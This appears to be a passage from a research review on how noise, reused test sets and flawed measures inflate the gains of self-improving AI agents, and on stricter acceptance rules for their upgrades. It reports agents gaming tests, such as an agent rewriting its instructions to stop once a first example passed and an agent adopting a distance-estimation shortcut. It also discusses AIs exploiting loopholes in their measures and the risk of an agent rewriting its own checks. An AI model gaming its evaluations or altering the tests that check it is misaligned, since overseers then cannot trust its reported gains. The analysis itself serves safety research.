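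Some self-improving agents only add to their memory. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-tested two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes down lessons after each task and consults them later. Agent Workflow Memory stores successful procedures, and ReasoningBank also stores lessons from failures. Neither method tests a lesson before keeping it, so the loop never picks a best-scoring candidate and the optimizer's curse does not arise within it. The curse can still arise if a developer runs the method several times and reports the best run.

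Scores vary a lot between runs. Ye and colleagues ran everything three times, and adding a memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 cases. On 180 tasks about a software-hosting site, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without a memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On map tasks, ReasoningBank's standard deviation was 3.9 points, so the best of three runs would be about 3.3 points above the method's average.

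Some of this variation comes from early accidents that stay in the agent's memory. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the trick afterwards.

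The average gain was small. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, but three runs were too few to distinguish this from no gain. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the rate to 54.1%. Earlier papers had reported gains of 7.2 percentage points for ReasoningBank and 3.6 for Agent Workflow Memory. The difference may not be due to luck, because those papers started with weaker agents that had more to learn.

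Even the 1.5 points depended on the order of the tasks. The benchmark begins with easier ones, so the agent's first lessons came mostly from successes. In one random order, ReasoningBank's success rate fell to 49.8%, five points below an agent with no memory. Repeating the run in the original order would not have revealed this dependence.

### Agents that do machine learning research

MLE-bench tests agents on machine learning engineering, using 75 past Kaggle competitions. In each competition, the agent trains models on the data provided and submits one solution. The agent chooses its submission by a validation score, computed on data it has set aside, and the benchmark grades the submission on hidden test data. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the submission would have earned at least a bronze medal.

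Toledo and colleagues showed in 2025 that their agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher if the agents had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. This gap compares two ways of choosing a solution rather than a score with the truth, so it is not an overstatement in the sense used so far. It is also an upper limit on how much better selection could raise the medal rate, since choosing by test score picks solutions that were lucky on the test data.

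*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the gap comes from. Agents in earlier systems often split the data at random for each solution, so a mediocre solution could win because it got an easy split. Some also made programming errors that inflated their scores. The paper's agent, also called AIRA2 and developed at Meta, uses one fixed split for all solutions. It trains on 80% of the labeled data, guides the search with another 10% and chooses the final solution on the last 10%. A separate program scores the solutions against answers the agent never sees.

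With a fixed split, all candidates face the same easy or hard cases, so much of the error no longer affects which one wins. On 30 of the competitions, AIRA2 ranked above an average of 81.5% of entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, whereas earlier agents had got worse with longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. If they are right, that decline was the optimizer's curse, and better measurement removed much of it.

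More recent results also suggest that long searches still help on this benchmark. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0% on all 75 competitions after 48 hours, 5.3 points above the next system in its comparison. Because the benchmark grades on hidden data, validation luck does not inflate this figure. But it comes from a single run, and with 75 competitions its standard error is about 5 points, so the order of the leading systems is uncertain. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports its held-out scores with standard errors, which lets readers judge such differences.

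Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, comes closer to an AI that works on AI. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and checks its validation score, where lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the old script. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this works because the score is a single, unambiguous number. But the score also depends on the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training.

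The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. *AutoScientists* (2026), which had teams of agents work on the same task, puts the noise between seeds at about 0.001. In one of Karpathy's overnight runs, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a gain of 0.028. The system compares each edit's score with the recorded score of the version before it, so luck in the intermediate steps cancels out of the total, leaving only the luck of the first and last runs. The luckiest of 1,000 identical runs would be about 0.003 better than average, so seed luck can account for no more than about a tenth of the gain.

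The gains from single steps are less certain. One of the seven improvements that the agents in AutoScientists accepted was worth only 0.0004. With noise of 0.001, a useless edit would do at least that well in about one comparison in three. The agents confirmed this step with a second seed, which helps, but two runs are few for so small a difference. In Karpathy's own project, at least one apparent gain, from a warm-up phase at the start of training, did not reproduce.

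Reusing the same validation text causes a separate error that new seeds don't remove. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) defines this error as the difference between a model's loss on the validation set and its loss on all such data. The gap could in theory become large after many rounds, and the paper tries to explain why it stays small in ordinary machine learning research. Judging by its title, the explanation is that the solution can be described in few tokens. The formula for normal errors shows why description length would matter. An edit that takes ten tokens to describe, from a vocabulary of 100,000, is one of 10⁵⁰ possible edits. However the agent searches among them, the average overstatement can't exceed √(2 ln 10⁵⁰) times the noise, or about 15 times. That is still small if the validation text is long enough to make the noise tiny.

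Later versions of the loop have made larger gains. *Rehearse* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several edits, predicts which will work best and runs only that one. After 100 experiments of 30 minutes each, it had improved the validation score by an average of 10.7% over five runs. The same score decides which edits to keep, but the gain is roughly a hundred times the noise between seeds.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested a loop of this kind, in which coding agents started from an empty stub and wrote a program that aligns recordings of Quran recitation with the text. The winning program did about ten times better on held-out data than one that engineers had refined by hand for months, and it replaced the engineers' version in the finished application.

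### Changes to the weights

The measurement problem takes a different form when an AI trains itself, because training changes its weights. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined a common way of showing that self-training teaches a model something new. Researchers have the original model answer each problem many times and note the problems it never solves. They then train the model and count how many of those problems it solves at least once.

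The team applied this test to Qwen3-8B without training it further. The model attempted each of 60 competition math problems 128 times and never solved 25 of them. When it tried again, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once in 128 attempts. Over 110 such comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, it appeared to have gained the ability to solve an average of 17.6% of the problems it had not solved before.

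This is the winner's curse in reverse, because choosing the problems with the lowest scores selects those on which the model was unlucky. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts in about 28% of tests, and then has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. The size of this effect matters for the debate about self-training because, by the same measure, models trained with two such methods appeared to learn to solve 17 to 36% of the unsolved problems, which is within the range that the untrained model reached by chance.

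Xu, Yan and colleagues then pooled all the original model's attempts, 1,408 per problem, and tested each problem separately. Among the 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, while self-training improved zero to two. On a larger set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, self-training made it lose the ability to solve 88 to 106, compared with about 8 from chance alone. Gains on other problems can hide such losses in an average score.

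Scoring each problem with a single answer also adds noise. On 200 easier math problems, the untrained model's result changed on 7.5% of them between two tests, even at temperature zero, mostly because of how the server groups requests. Changes at that rate alone add 2.7 points of noise on 100 tasks.

All the systems that choose among candidates, from GEPA to autoresearch, score them on a limited test and keep a winner. Noise, search breadth and true spread would also determine the overstatement for an AI that chose among versions of its own weights or core code, but their values could be quite different. Rewriting an instruction takes little compute, so an agent can try a hundred versions on a few items each, and the overstatement is greatest under those conditions. Training a large model takes far more compute, so developers can try fewer candidates, and testing each one thoroughly adds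 little by comparison.

On the other hand, new weights can change the answer to every question, so the results of two versions may differ on many more tasks than the results of two instructions do. The true effects could also be larger. A better training method might bring a gain far above the noise, as in autoresearch, and a damaging one might cause a loss that no reworded instruction could. Hu and Tang tested only instructions on short tasks, with models of at most 27 billion parameters, and they make no claims about recursive self-improvement. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained weights, but they followed single training runs rather than choosing the best of many. Autoresearch is therefore the closest measurement of an AI choosing among changes to how a model learns, but its model is small, and the agent that edits the script is not the model it trains.

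## Can stricter acceptance rules keep bad upgrades out over many rounds?

Stricter acceptance rules keep most bad upgrades out, but they also reject many good ones. In two studies where the starting system had serious planted faults, moderately strict rules reduced final performance only slightly on average. In one of them, however, the strictest rules blocked nearly every upgrade and lost most of the gain. In a pre-registered comparison without planted faults, no strict rule led to a better final system than the keep-if-better rule.

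### Errors add up

Suppose the agent runs a fresh test in each round that lets 5% of useless edits pass. If all its edits are useless, it has a 64% chance of adopting at least one within 20 rounds and an 87% chance within 40. Any harmful edit it adopts stays in place, and the agent builds its later edits on top of it.

The keep-if-better rule lets through far more bad edits. Hu and Tang prove that if every edit is equally harmful and the agent draws fresh tasks each round, its true performance drifts steadily downward even though every adopted edit appears to be a gain. Suppose each edit lowers the true score by 3 points, and the agent tests one edit per round with noise of 5 points. An edit passes about 27% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the agent adopts five or six edits, and its measured gains total about 17 points while its true score falls by about 16. If it picks the highest-scoring of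 ten such edits each round, it adopts one almost every time and loses nearly 3 points per round.

Such a decline would eventually slow, because a worse agent is easier to improve. The proof covers only the period when edits stay equally harmful.

### Reusing the same tasks

Most systems score every candidate on the same selection set instead of drawing fresh tasks each round. The agent can therefore adapt later candidates to earlier scores, and the overstatement can then grow much faster than single-round formulas predict.

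An extreme example shows how much faster. Suppose the 100 tasks are yes/no questions, and an agent that knows nothing submits 100 random sets of answers. Each set has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best one scores about 62.5% by luck. The agent can score higher by combining the sets. It reverses all the answers in any set that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 54%, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The vote scores about 79% on these 100 questions but would still score 50% on new ones. With 1,000 random sets, the vote scores about 99%, while the best single set scores about 66%.

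If the agent fixes all K candidates before it sees any score, the overstatement grows roughly as √((ln K)/n), where n is the number of tasks. Wide searches are fairly safe because this growth is only logarithmic in K under the square root. Adaptive reuse can remove the logarithm, as in the voting example, where the overstatement grows as √(K/n) until the score nears 100%.

Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in a 2015 paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions. Their remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old one, so competitors learn little from each submission. With K submissions and n tasks, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (ln(Kn)/n)^(1/3). It again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it shrinks more slowly as tasks are added. For 100 submissions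 and 100 tasks the expression comes to 45 points, so the guarantee is useless for a selection set this small. Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy the same year, called the reusable holdout. It returns a model's score on the training data unless the held-out score differs from it by more than a slightly random threshold, so researchers learn about the held-out data mainly when they have overfitted.

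Machine learning benchmarks have remained more reliable after years of reuse than the worst case would suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers thought the new images were slightly harder and found little sign that reuse had caused the drop.

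One reason is that ImageNet has 50,000 test images, so chance error in a score is only about 0.2 points. Researchers also look for methods that work in general, rather than combining random guesses as the voting attack does. Their models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand models amount to far fewer independent tries. A self-improving agent has less protection because it may have only a few dozen tasks and may be able to read its failures on them.

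### When the incumbent was lucky

Reusing the same tasks also has an opposite effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score as long as the tasks stay the same, and every later candidate has to beat that score.

Suppose the incumbent solved 57 of the 100 tasks, but its true success rate is 50%. A new edit with a true rate of 53% is 3 points better, but if it doesn't share the incumbent's luck, it solves 53 of these tasks on average and appears 4 points worse. The incumbent's score is now fixed, which removes about half of the noise variance in the measured gain and leaves a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The better edit therefore passes only about 13% of the time, compared with 73% on fresh tasks.

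Lock-in blocks harmful edits even more effectively. An edit that makes the agent 3 points worse would pass 27% of the time on fresh tasks but only about 0.2% of the time against this lucky incumbent. So reusing tasks can accidentally make the keep-if-better rule stricter. The effect is weaker when later edits inherit more of the incumbent's luck. An edit that changes only a few words may solve the same tasks the incumbent solved by luck, and so face almost no extra hurdle.

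Hu and Tang's data fit this account but don't prove it. With 16 selection items, the measured gains of edits adopted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, whereas a model that assumes fresh tasks predicts 9.7. In runs with 256 items, the share of edits that scored above the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that were better on held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%. This difference may overstate how many improvements were missed, because nearly all of the late ones were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, and some or all of them may not have been real.

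A small experiment by Hu and Tang compared fresh test items with reused ones. When the loop drew 64 new items every round, it adopted 33 edits over three runs, 39% of them harmful. When it reused the same 64 items, it adopted 16 edits, 25% of them harmful. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 with reused ones. Three runs on one task are weak evidence, and the fresh-item runs also had fewer valid edits to choose from. Still, the result is what one would expect if fresh tests cause drift and reused tests cause lock-in. An agent that switches to fresh items may therefore also need a stricter acceptance rule.

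### Betting on each disagreement

In *PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), ZayxShawn (2026) proposes an acceptance rule that works like a betting game. The agent compares one candidate with the incumbent, using only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each of these tasks. The wealth grows by half if the candidate solves the task and is halved if the incumbent does. The agent adopts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated error rate. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20. If the tasks run out first, the agent keeps the incumbent.

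Here is a sequence in which the candidate wins (W) 11 disagreements and loses (L) 2:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | W | W | L | W | W | W | W | L | W | W | W | W | W |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

The agent adopts the edit after the 13th disagreement, which takes about 52 tasks if the two versions disagree on a quarter of them. Eight wins in a row would have been enough for the agent to adopt it. The edit from the first section, with 16 wins and 9 losses, ends with a wealth of 1.28, so the agent rejects it unless most of the wins came early.

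The error rate follows from the fairness of the bets. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the agent's average wealth can't rise above 1, whenever it stops. If the wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, the average would be above 1. The agent can therefore check after every task and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

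This guarantee covers one candidate on fresh tasks. With 25 disagreements, a useless edit passes about 2.8% of the time. If the agent tests 100 useless edits and their errors are independent, at least one passes about 94% of the time. ZayxShawn states that the limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. In these experiments, a correction that spread the allowed errors over the whole run was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

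The size of the bet also limits which improvements the agent can find. Because a loss more than cancels a win, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. When the versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, that requires a true gain of about 6.5 points. An edit with a true gain of 5 points would pass about 15% of the time on 100 tasks, and less than half the time even with unlimited tasks. An edit with a true gain of 2 points would pass at most about 12% of the time with unlimited tasks. With smaller bets, the agent can detect smaller gains but takes longer to confirm large ones.

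ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that solved school math problems, with 40 selection tasks. In one experiment the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it was the one large improvement among many noisy edits. Under the keep-if-better rule, the agents adopted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of these were false acceptances. With PACE they removed the harmful line and adopted nothing else. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was the same under both rules. For the 3-billion model, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 without it, but the keep-if-better results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. An ordinary paired significance test did as well as PACE. When the planted line was milder, agents gained 14 points with PACE and 18 with the keep-if-better rule.

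In a second experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers were partly random. Under the keep-if-better rule, agents adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of these were false acceptances. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With PACE, agents adopted less than one edit per run on average, and their accuracy hardly changed.

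These percentages are approximate because the labels come from noisy measurements. ZayxShawn counted an edit as false if accuracy on 120 separate problems did not rise. If two versions disagree on a quarter of such problems, the noise in the measured change is about 4.6 points, so ZayxShawn probably counted some small improvements as false and some harmful edits as real.

### A lifetime error budget

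The Statistical Gödel Machine, described earlier, limits errors over the system's whole lifetime as well as in each test of a single winner. Wu and colleagues set a total error budget δ and allow the k-th confirmation test an error rate of δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ at 5%, the first test may pass a useless edit 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), almost all the terms cancel in the sum, and the total approaches δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. So there is at least a 95% chance that every edit the system ever adopts is a real improvement on the tasks it measures.

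The guarantee holds only if the system sets aside the allowance for each test before it sees any results. Failed tests must use up their allowance too, and a restart must not reset the count. The edits also must not be able to change the test, the test data or the record of the budget, so the system can't freely rewrite the part of itself that checks its edits.

As the allowance shrinks, the agent needs stronger evidence. The table applies the schedule to the running example. The third column shows how many of the 25 disagreements on 100 tasks an edit must win. The last column shows how many tasks the agent needs for an 80% chance of adopting an edit that gains 2 points.

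| Attempt | Allowed error rate | Wins needed out of 25 | Tasks to confirm a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 18 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 22 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 24 | 17,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25 | 23,800 |

If the agent always uses 100 tasks with 25 disagreements, even 25 wins out of 25 aren't enough to accept an upgrade from the 1,295th attempt on. If it can use larger tests as it goes, the thousandth attempt needs only about five times as many tasks as the first.

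Wu and colleagues calculated this loss of power for one of their simulations, in which each observation is either a win or a loss and a good edit wins 55% of them. With at most 512 observations, an ordinary test at the 5% level detects the edit 28.7% of the time. Under the lifetime budget, the chance of detecting it falls to 23.6% on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1.0% on the fortieth. These chances are low partly because of the betting test they used, but even the best possible test would detect the edit only 14.6% of the time on the tenth attempt, compared with 73% at the 5% level.

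Wu and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions such a system adopts only finitely many upgrades, even if it runs forever and good edits never run out. The error allowances must add up to at most some finite number δ. The strength of the evidence from any single test must also be limited, so that no result is more than C times as likely for a good edit as for a useless one, with the same C for every attempt. If a useless edit passes the k-th test with a probability of at most αₖ, a good edit then passes with a probability of at most C × αₖ. Over all attempts, the expected number of adopted edits is therefore at most C × δ. Because this is finite, the chance of infinitely many adoptions is zero.

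The theorem shows that an agent with a fixed lifetime error budget can't keep improving forever if the evidence from each test has a fixed limit. But the theorem's limit on the number of upgrades is too large to matter in practice. For tests with 512 win-or-loss observations, C is 2⁵¹², and the limit exceeds 10¹⁵². The theorem also doesn't apply if the tests keep growing, since the evidence from a single test then has no fixed limit.

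In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated a system that adjusts the settings of a program for computing integrals. They ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. When the system adopted any edit that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one false acceptance. With the lifetime budget, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% confirmation test without a lifetime budget also produced no false acceptances and reached the same success rate with fewer evaluations. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from confirming edits on more tasks, not from the lifetime budget.

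In their second set of simulations, the lifetime budget and the ordinary test did perform differently. The lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, though nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless edits rather than harmful ones. When good edits brought small gains, runs with the lifetime budget improved only about a quarter as much in total as runs with the ordinary test.

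Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real image classifier. A version trained further at a lower learning rate won 3,941 disagreements with the original and lost 954, so the system adopted it. The next candidate, trained from that version, scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the confirmation test it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the system rejected it.

### Limiting the share of harmful upgrades

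A single false acceptance uses up all the error a lifetime budget allows, even if the system has also made fifty good upgrades. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead proposes a rule called TRUST, which keeps the expected share of adopted upgrades that do serious harm at or below 30%. Serious harm means a loss at or above a chosen threshold, set to 10 points in the main experiments.

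TRUST also tests candidates by betting, but its allowed error rate can rise as it adopts upgrades. With a 30% budget and 30 planned rounds, each round uses 1 percentage point by default. The test's allowed error rate is that point multiplied by one more than the number of upgrades adopted so far, so it starts at 1% and rises to 2% after one adopted upgrade and 5% after four. The rate can rise because a harmful upgrade makes up a smaller share of the total when the system has already adopted others. For example, a harmful fifth upgrade accounts for at most one fifth of the total, so a 5% chance of adopting it adds at most 1 percentage point to the expected harmful share. The same limit applies to every round, which keeps the expected harmful share to at most 30% over the whole run.

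Two features adapt the rule to self-improving agents. Before the test, a language model reads each proposed edit and its history and assigns a larger part of the error budget to edits that look promising. If it judges badly, the system may miss good edits, but the 30% limit still holds. TRUST also requires more evidence from tasks the system has used before. It assumes that reuse raises a harmful candidate's average score by no more than a set amount, about 2 points in the main experiments. The proof depends on that assumption, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right amount from data.

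The experiments tested the rule with two language models on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems. Each run had 30 rounds, and each round's test used 40 tasks from a pool of 200. Under the keep-if-better rule, 45.59% of adopted upgrades failed to improve the score on 300 held-out tasks, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. This measure is stricter than the one in the proof because it counts every adopted upgrade that brought no improvement, including those with no effect, so the result is much better than the theorem guarantees.

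In one false acceptance, a programming agent changed its instructions so that it would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 tasks, the new version did better on four and worse on two, and its average score rose by 4 points. On the 300 held-out problems, however, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems was about days off in a Martian year. The first example contained only whole weeks, so the new version's program passed it but failed the second.

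The 10-point tolerance lets TRUST adopt upgrades on such small tests. Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance in one setting. At zero tolerance, the system adopted no upgrades. It gained 4.9 points with a tolerance of 5 points and 11.6 with a tolerance of 10. Raising the tolerance to 15 brought no further gain, and 58% of the upgrades adopted at that level were no improvement.

A tolerance also allows slow decline. Ten upgrades that each lose 5 points could lower the system's performance by 50 points in total, though none would count as harmful under the 10-point definition. Medical statisticians call this danger bio-creep. A new treatment can win approval by being not much worse than the current one, and a series of such approvals can lead to a treatment much worse than the original. As Wu and colleagues recount, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the problem in 2021 for medical machine-learning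 software that is repeatedly updated. They compared new versions with previously approved ones, using data collected while the software was in use. They also noted that a policy with a fixed error budget becomes less and less likely to approve good updates.

A self-improving agent could guard against bio-creep by testing each edit against both the agent's original version and its current one. In the experiments with TRUST, no serious decline occurred at the 10-point tolerance. The largest drop in held-out score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 under the keep-if-better rule.

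### Do stricter rules lead to better systems?

A stricter rule can reduce false acceptances without producing a better final system, because it may also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang therefore also compared acceptance rules by final held-out gain in their main experiment, whose design they had fixed in advance. The split test chooses an edit on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The Bayesian rule uses a prior from earlier runs and adopts the edit with the highest posterior mean if that mean is positive. The table shows the average gain and the total number of adopted edits across the experiment's four combinations of model and task.

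| Rule | Real gain, 16 items | Harmful edits adopted, 16 items | Real gain, 64 items | Harmful edits adopted, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 7.2 | 19 of 69 | 9.3 | 34 of 111 |
| Split test | 5.6 | 5 of 31 | 8.6 | 16 of 60 |
| Bayesian rule | 5.0 | 15 of 50 | 8.1 | 25 of 82 |
| Significance test at 5% | 2.0 | 0 of 3 | 7.7 | 5 of 28 |

With 16 items, the significance test rejected every harmful edit, but it also rejected almost every other edit. With 64 items it did much better, but still worse than the keep-if-better rule. The split test and the Bayesian rule also did worse than keep-if-better with 16 items, though those differences could be due to chance. A substantial benefit is still unlikely, since the 95% interval for the Bayesian rule runs from 4.3 points worse than keep-if-better to 0.1 points better.

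The same rules had looked useful in a separate, exploratory analysis of single decisions. With 16 fresh items, the average decision under the keep-if-better rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it adopted an edit in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for keep-if-better. About half of the edits it adopted were still harmful. With 128 items, its advantage almost disappeared. Hu and Tang tested PACE only in this analysis. It gained just 0.02 points per decision with 16 items, because it requires at least eight more wins than losses, which such a small test rarely produces.

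The selection set stayed the same throughout each run, so lock-in may already have blocked many of the harmful edits that a stricter rule would have caught. This would explain why the stricter rule's advantage in single decisions did not carry over to whole runs, although Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

Lock-in may also explain part of the disagreement with the more favorable studies. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once on each item and stored the result, so an incumbent that scored too high by luck kept that score. Gao and colleagues drew a new sample of 40 from 200 tasks each round, and in ZayxShawn's second experiment the models' answers varied at random. Both designs add new noise to the comparisons, which makes drift more likely under the keep-if-better rule and leaves more drift for a stricter rule to prevent.

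How much a strict rule misses also depends on the size of the available improvements. ZayxShawn's first experiment had one planted fault, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A candidate that much better quickly wins eight disagreements in a row, so a strict rule loses nothing by waiting for them. Gao and colleagues also planted weaknesses in the starting system, in one setting by instructing the model to answer every question with the first title shown and ignore the rest. But in Hu and Tang's runs on sorting questions, the Qwen2.5 models made 38 to 54% of their total gain in the first round and the rest in later steps. A strict test on 16 or 64 items misses many steps of that size.

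The studies also emphasize different outcomes, but they agree that a sufficiently strict test reduces false acceptances. Their results on final performance are closer than their headlines suggest. Averaged over Gao and colleagues' six settings, the final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with the keep-if-better rule and 22.4 with PACE. TRUST did better than keep-if-better in four settings and worse in two, and the average difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of roughly 0.9. TRUST adopted only 11 to 21% of the available improvements, compared with 38 to 60% under keep-if-better, so it reached a similar result with far fewer changes.

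Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's rule adopted almost no upgrades in the same experiments. This was mostly because the tests were small and both versions used general-purpose bounds, which are much more cautious than the exact test in the running example. With 40 tasks, one version required a measured gain of at least 32 points in the first round and more in each later round. A lifetime budget with an exact test and thousands of tasks would do better.

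Whether to use a strict rule therefore depends on how much harm a bad edit could do. If the agent can easily undo a bad edit and only its average score matters, the keep-if-better rule on a larger selection set is a reasonable choice. If a bad edit could do lasting damage, an agent might prefer the significance test. In Hu and Tang's comparison with 16 items, the test let through no harmful edits while keep-if-better let through 19, but the test's average gain was about 5 points lower.

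## Which errors does more testing leave in place?

Testing on more tasks reduces the chance error in a measured gain, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, which is the gap between what the test measures and what matters. If that gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across edits, the best of 1,000 edits still looks 5.8 points better than it is after unlimited testing. A search can also find edits that exploit a flaw in the test, in which case a wider search can select a worse upgrade. Some harms, such as rare failures and damage to the agent's ability to improve later, barely affect the score.

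### The error floor

The 100 tasks in the running example might all be in one programming language, or might check that a program works but not that people can maintain it. If they are all in one language, an edit that helps only with that language gains more on this test than on all the tasks that matter. Running 10,000 more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

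Let b be the standard deviation of this systematic error across edits, and assume for now that the error is normal, averages zero and is independent of the true effect. With n tasks and a variance of v per task, the total error in a measured gain has the variance

v/n + b².

Adding tasks shrinks only the first term. With v at 0.25 and b at 2 points, the two terms are equal at 625 tasks, and beyond that most of the error is systematic. b includes only the systematic error that differs between edits, because a flaw that favors every edit equally would inflate the results in the log without changing which edit wins.

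The earlier formulas for the winner still apply, with this sum in place of e². The table shows the best of 1,000 edits when the edits' true effects have a spread of 1 point and an average of zero.

| Tasks per edit | Measured, b = 0 | True, b = 0 | Measured, b = 2 | True, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
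| Unlimited | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. The best of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.2 points. Only a fifth of that is real, because 1²/(1² + 2²) is 0.2. The test therefore overrates the winner by 5.8 points, and the agent gets less than half the improvement it would have gotten with a flawless test.

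Retesting the winner on new tasks doesn't remove the error caused by a flaw that those tasks share with the original ones. If the agent picks the best of 1,000 edits on 100 tasks and then retests it on a large held-out set with the same flaw, the held-out gain averages 3.0 points, while the true gain averages 0.6. The retest removes the error due to luck, but the remaining error of 2.4 points still grows with the number of edits the agent tries.

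The agent can't estimate b from one kind of test, so it needs to compare results from a different kind. Zhang and colleagues ran their Darwin Gödel Machine separately on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, then tried each run's best agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, compared with 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Anyone whose real work resembled SWE-bench would have greatly overrated the Polyglot winner from its Polyglot score.

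### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind it. The regressional kind is the optimizer's curse, where selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The error floor above is an example, with noise that more testing doesn't average out. A higher score still indicates a better edit on average, and a wider search still helps.

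In the extremal kind, selection favors candidates from a region where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. People would check the gauge in ordinary weather, when its readings may be excellent.

Extremal errors can make a wide search harmful. Suppose that one edit in a thousand exploits a flaw in the agent's test, so that it appears to gain 20 points however many tasks the agent runs, but actually loses 10. The true effects of the other edits have a spread of 1 point, and the agent measures them perfectly.

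| Search breadth K | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13.8 | −5.1 |

The agent does best with 30 or 40 candidates and worse with fewer or more. Heavy-tailed chance errors produced a similar rise and fall, but a fresh test would reveal them, while it would miss an exploit because the exploit passes that test too.

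Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that an AI that maximizes a measure U of some true value V will tend to find the places where U exceeds V. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to cheat. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller loopholes.

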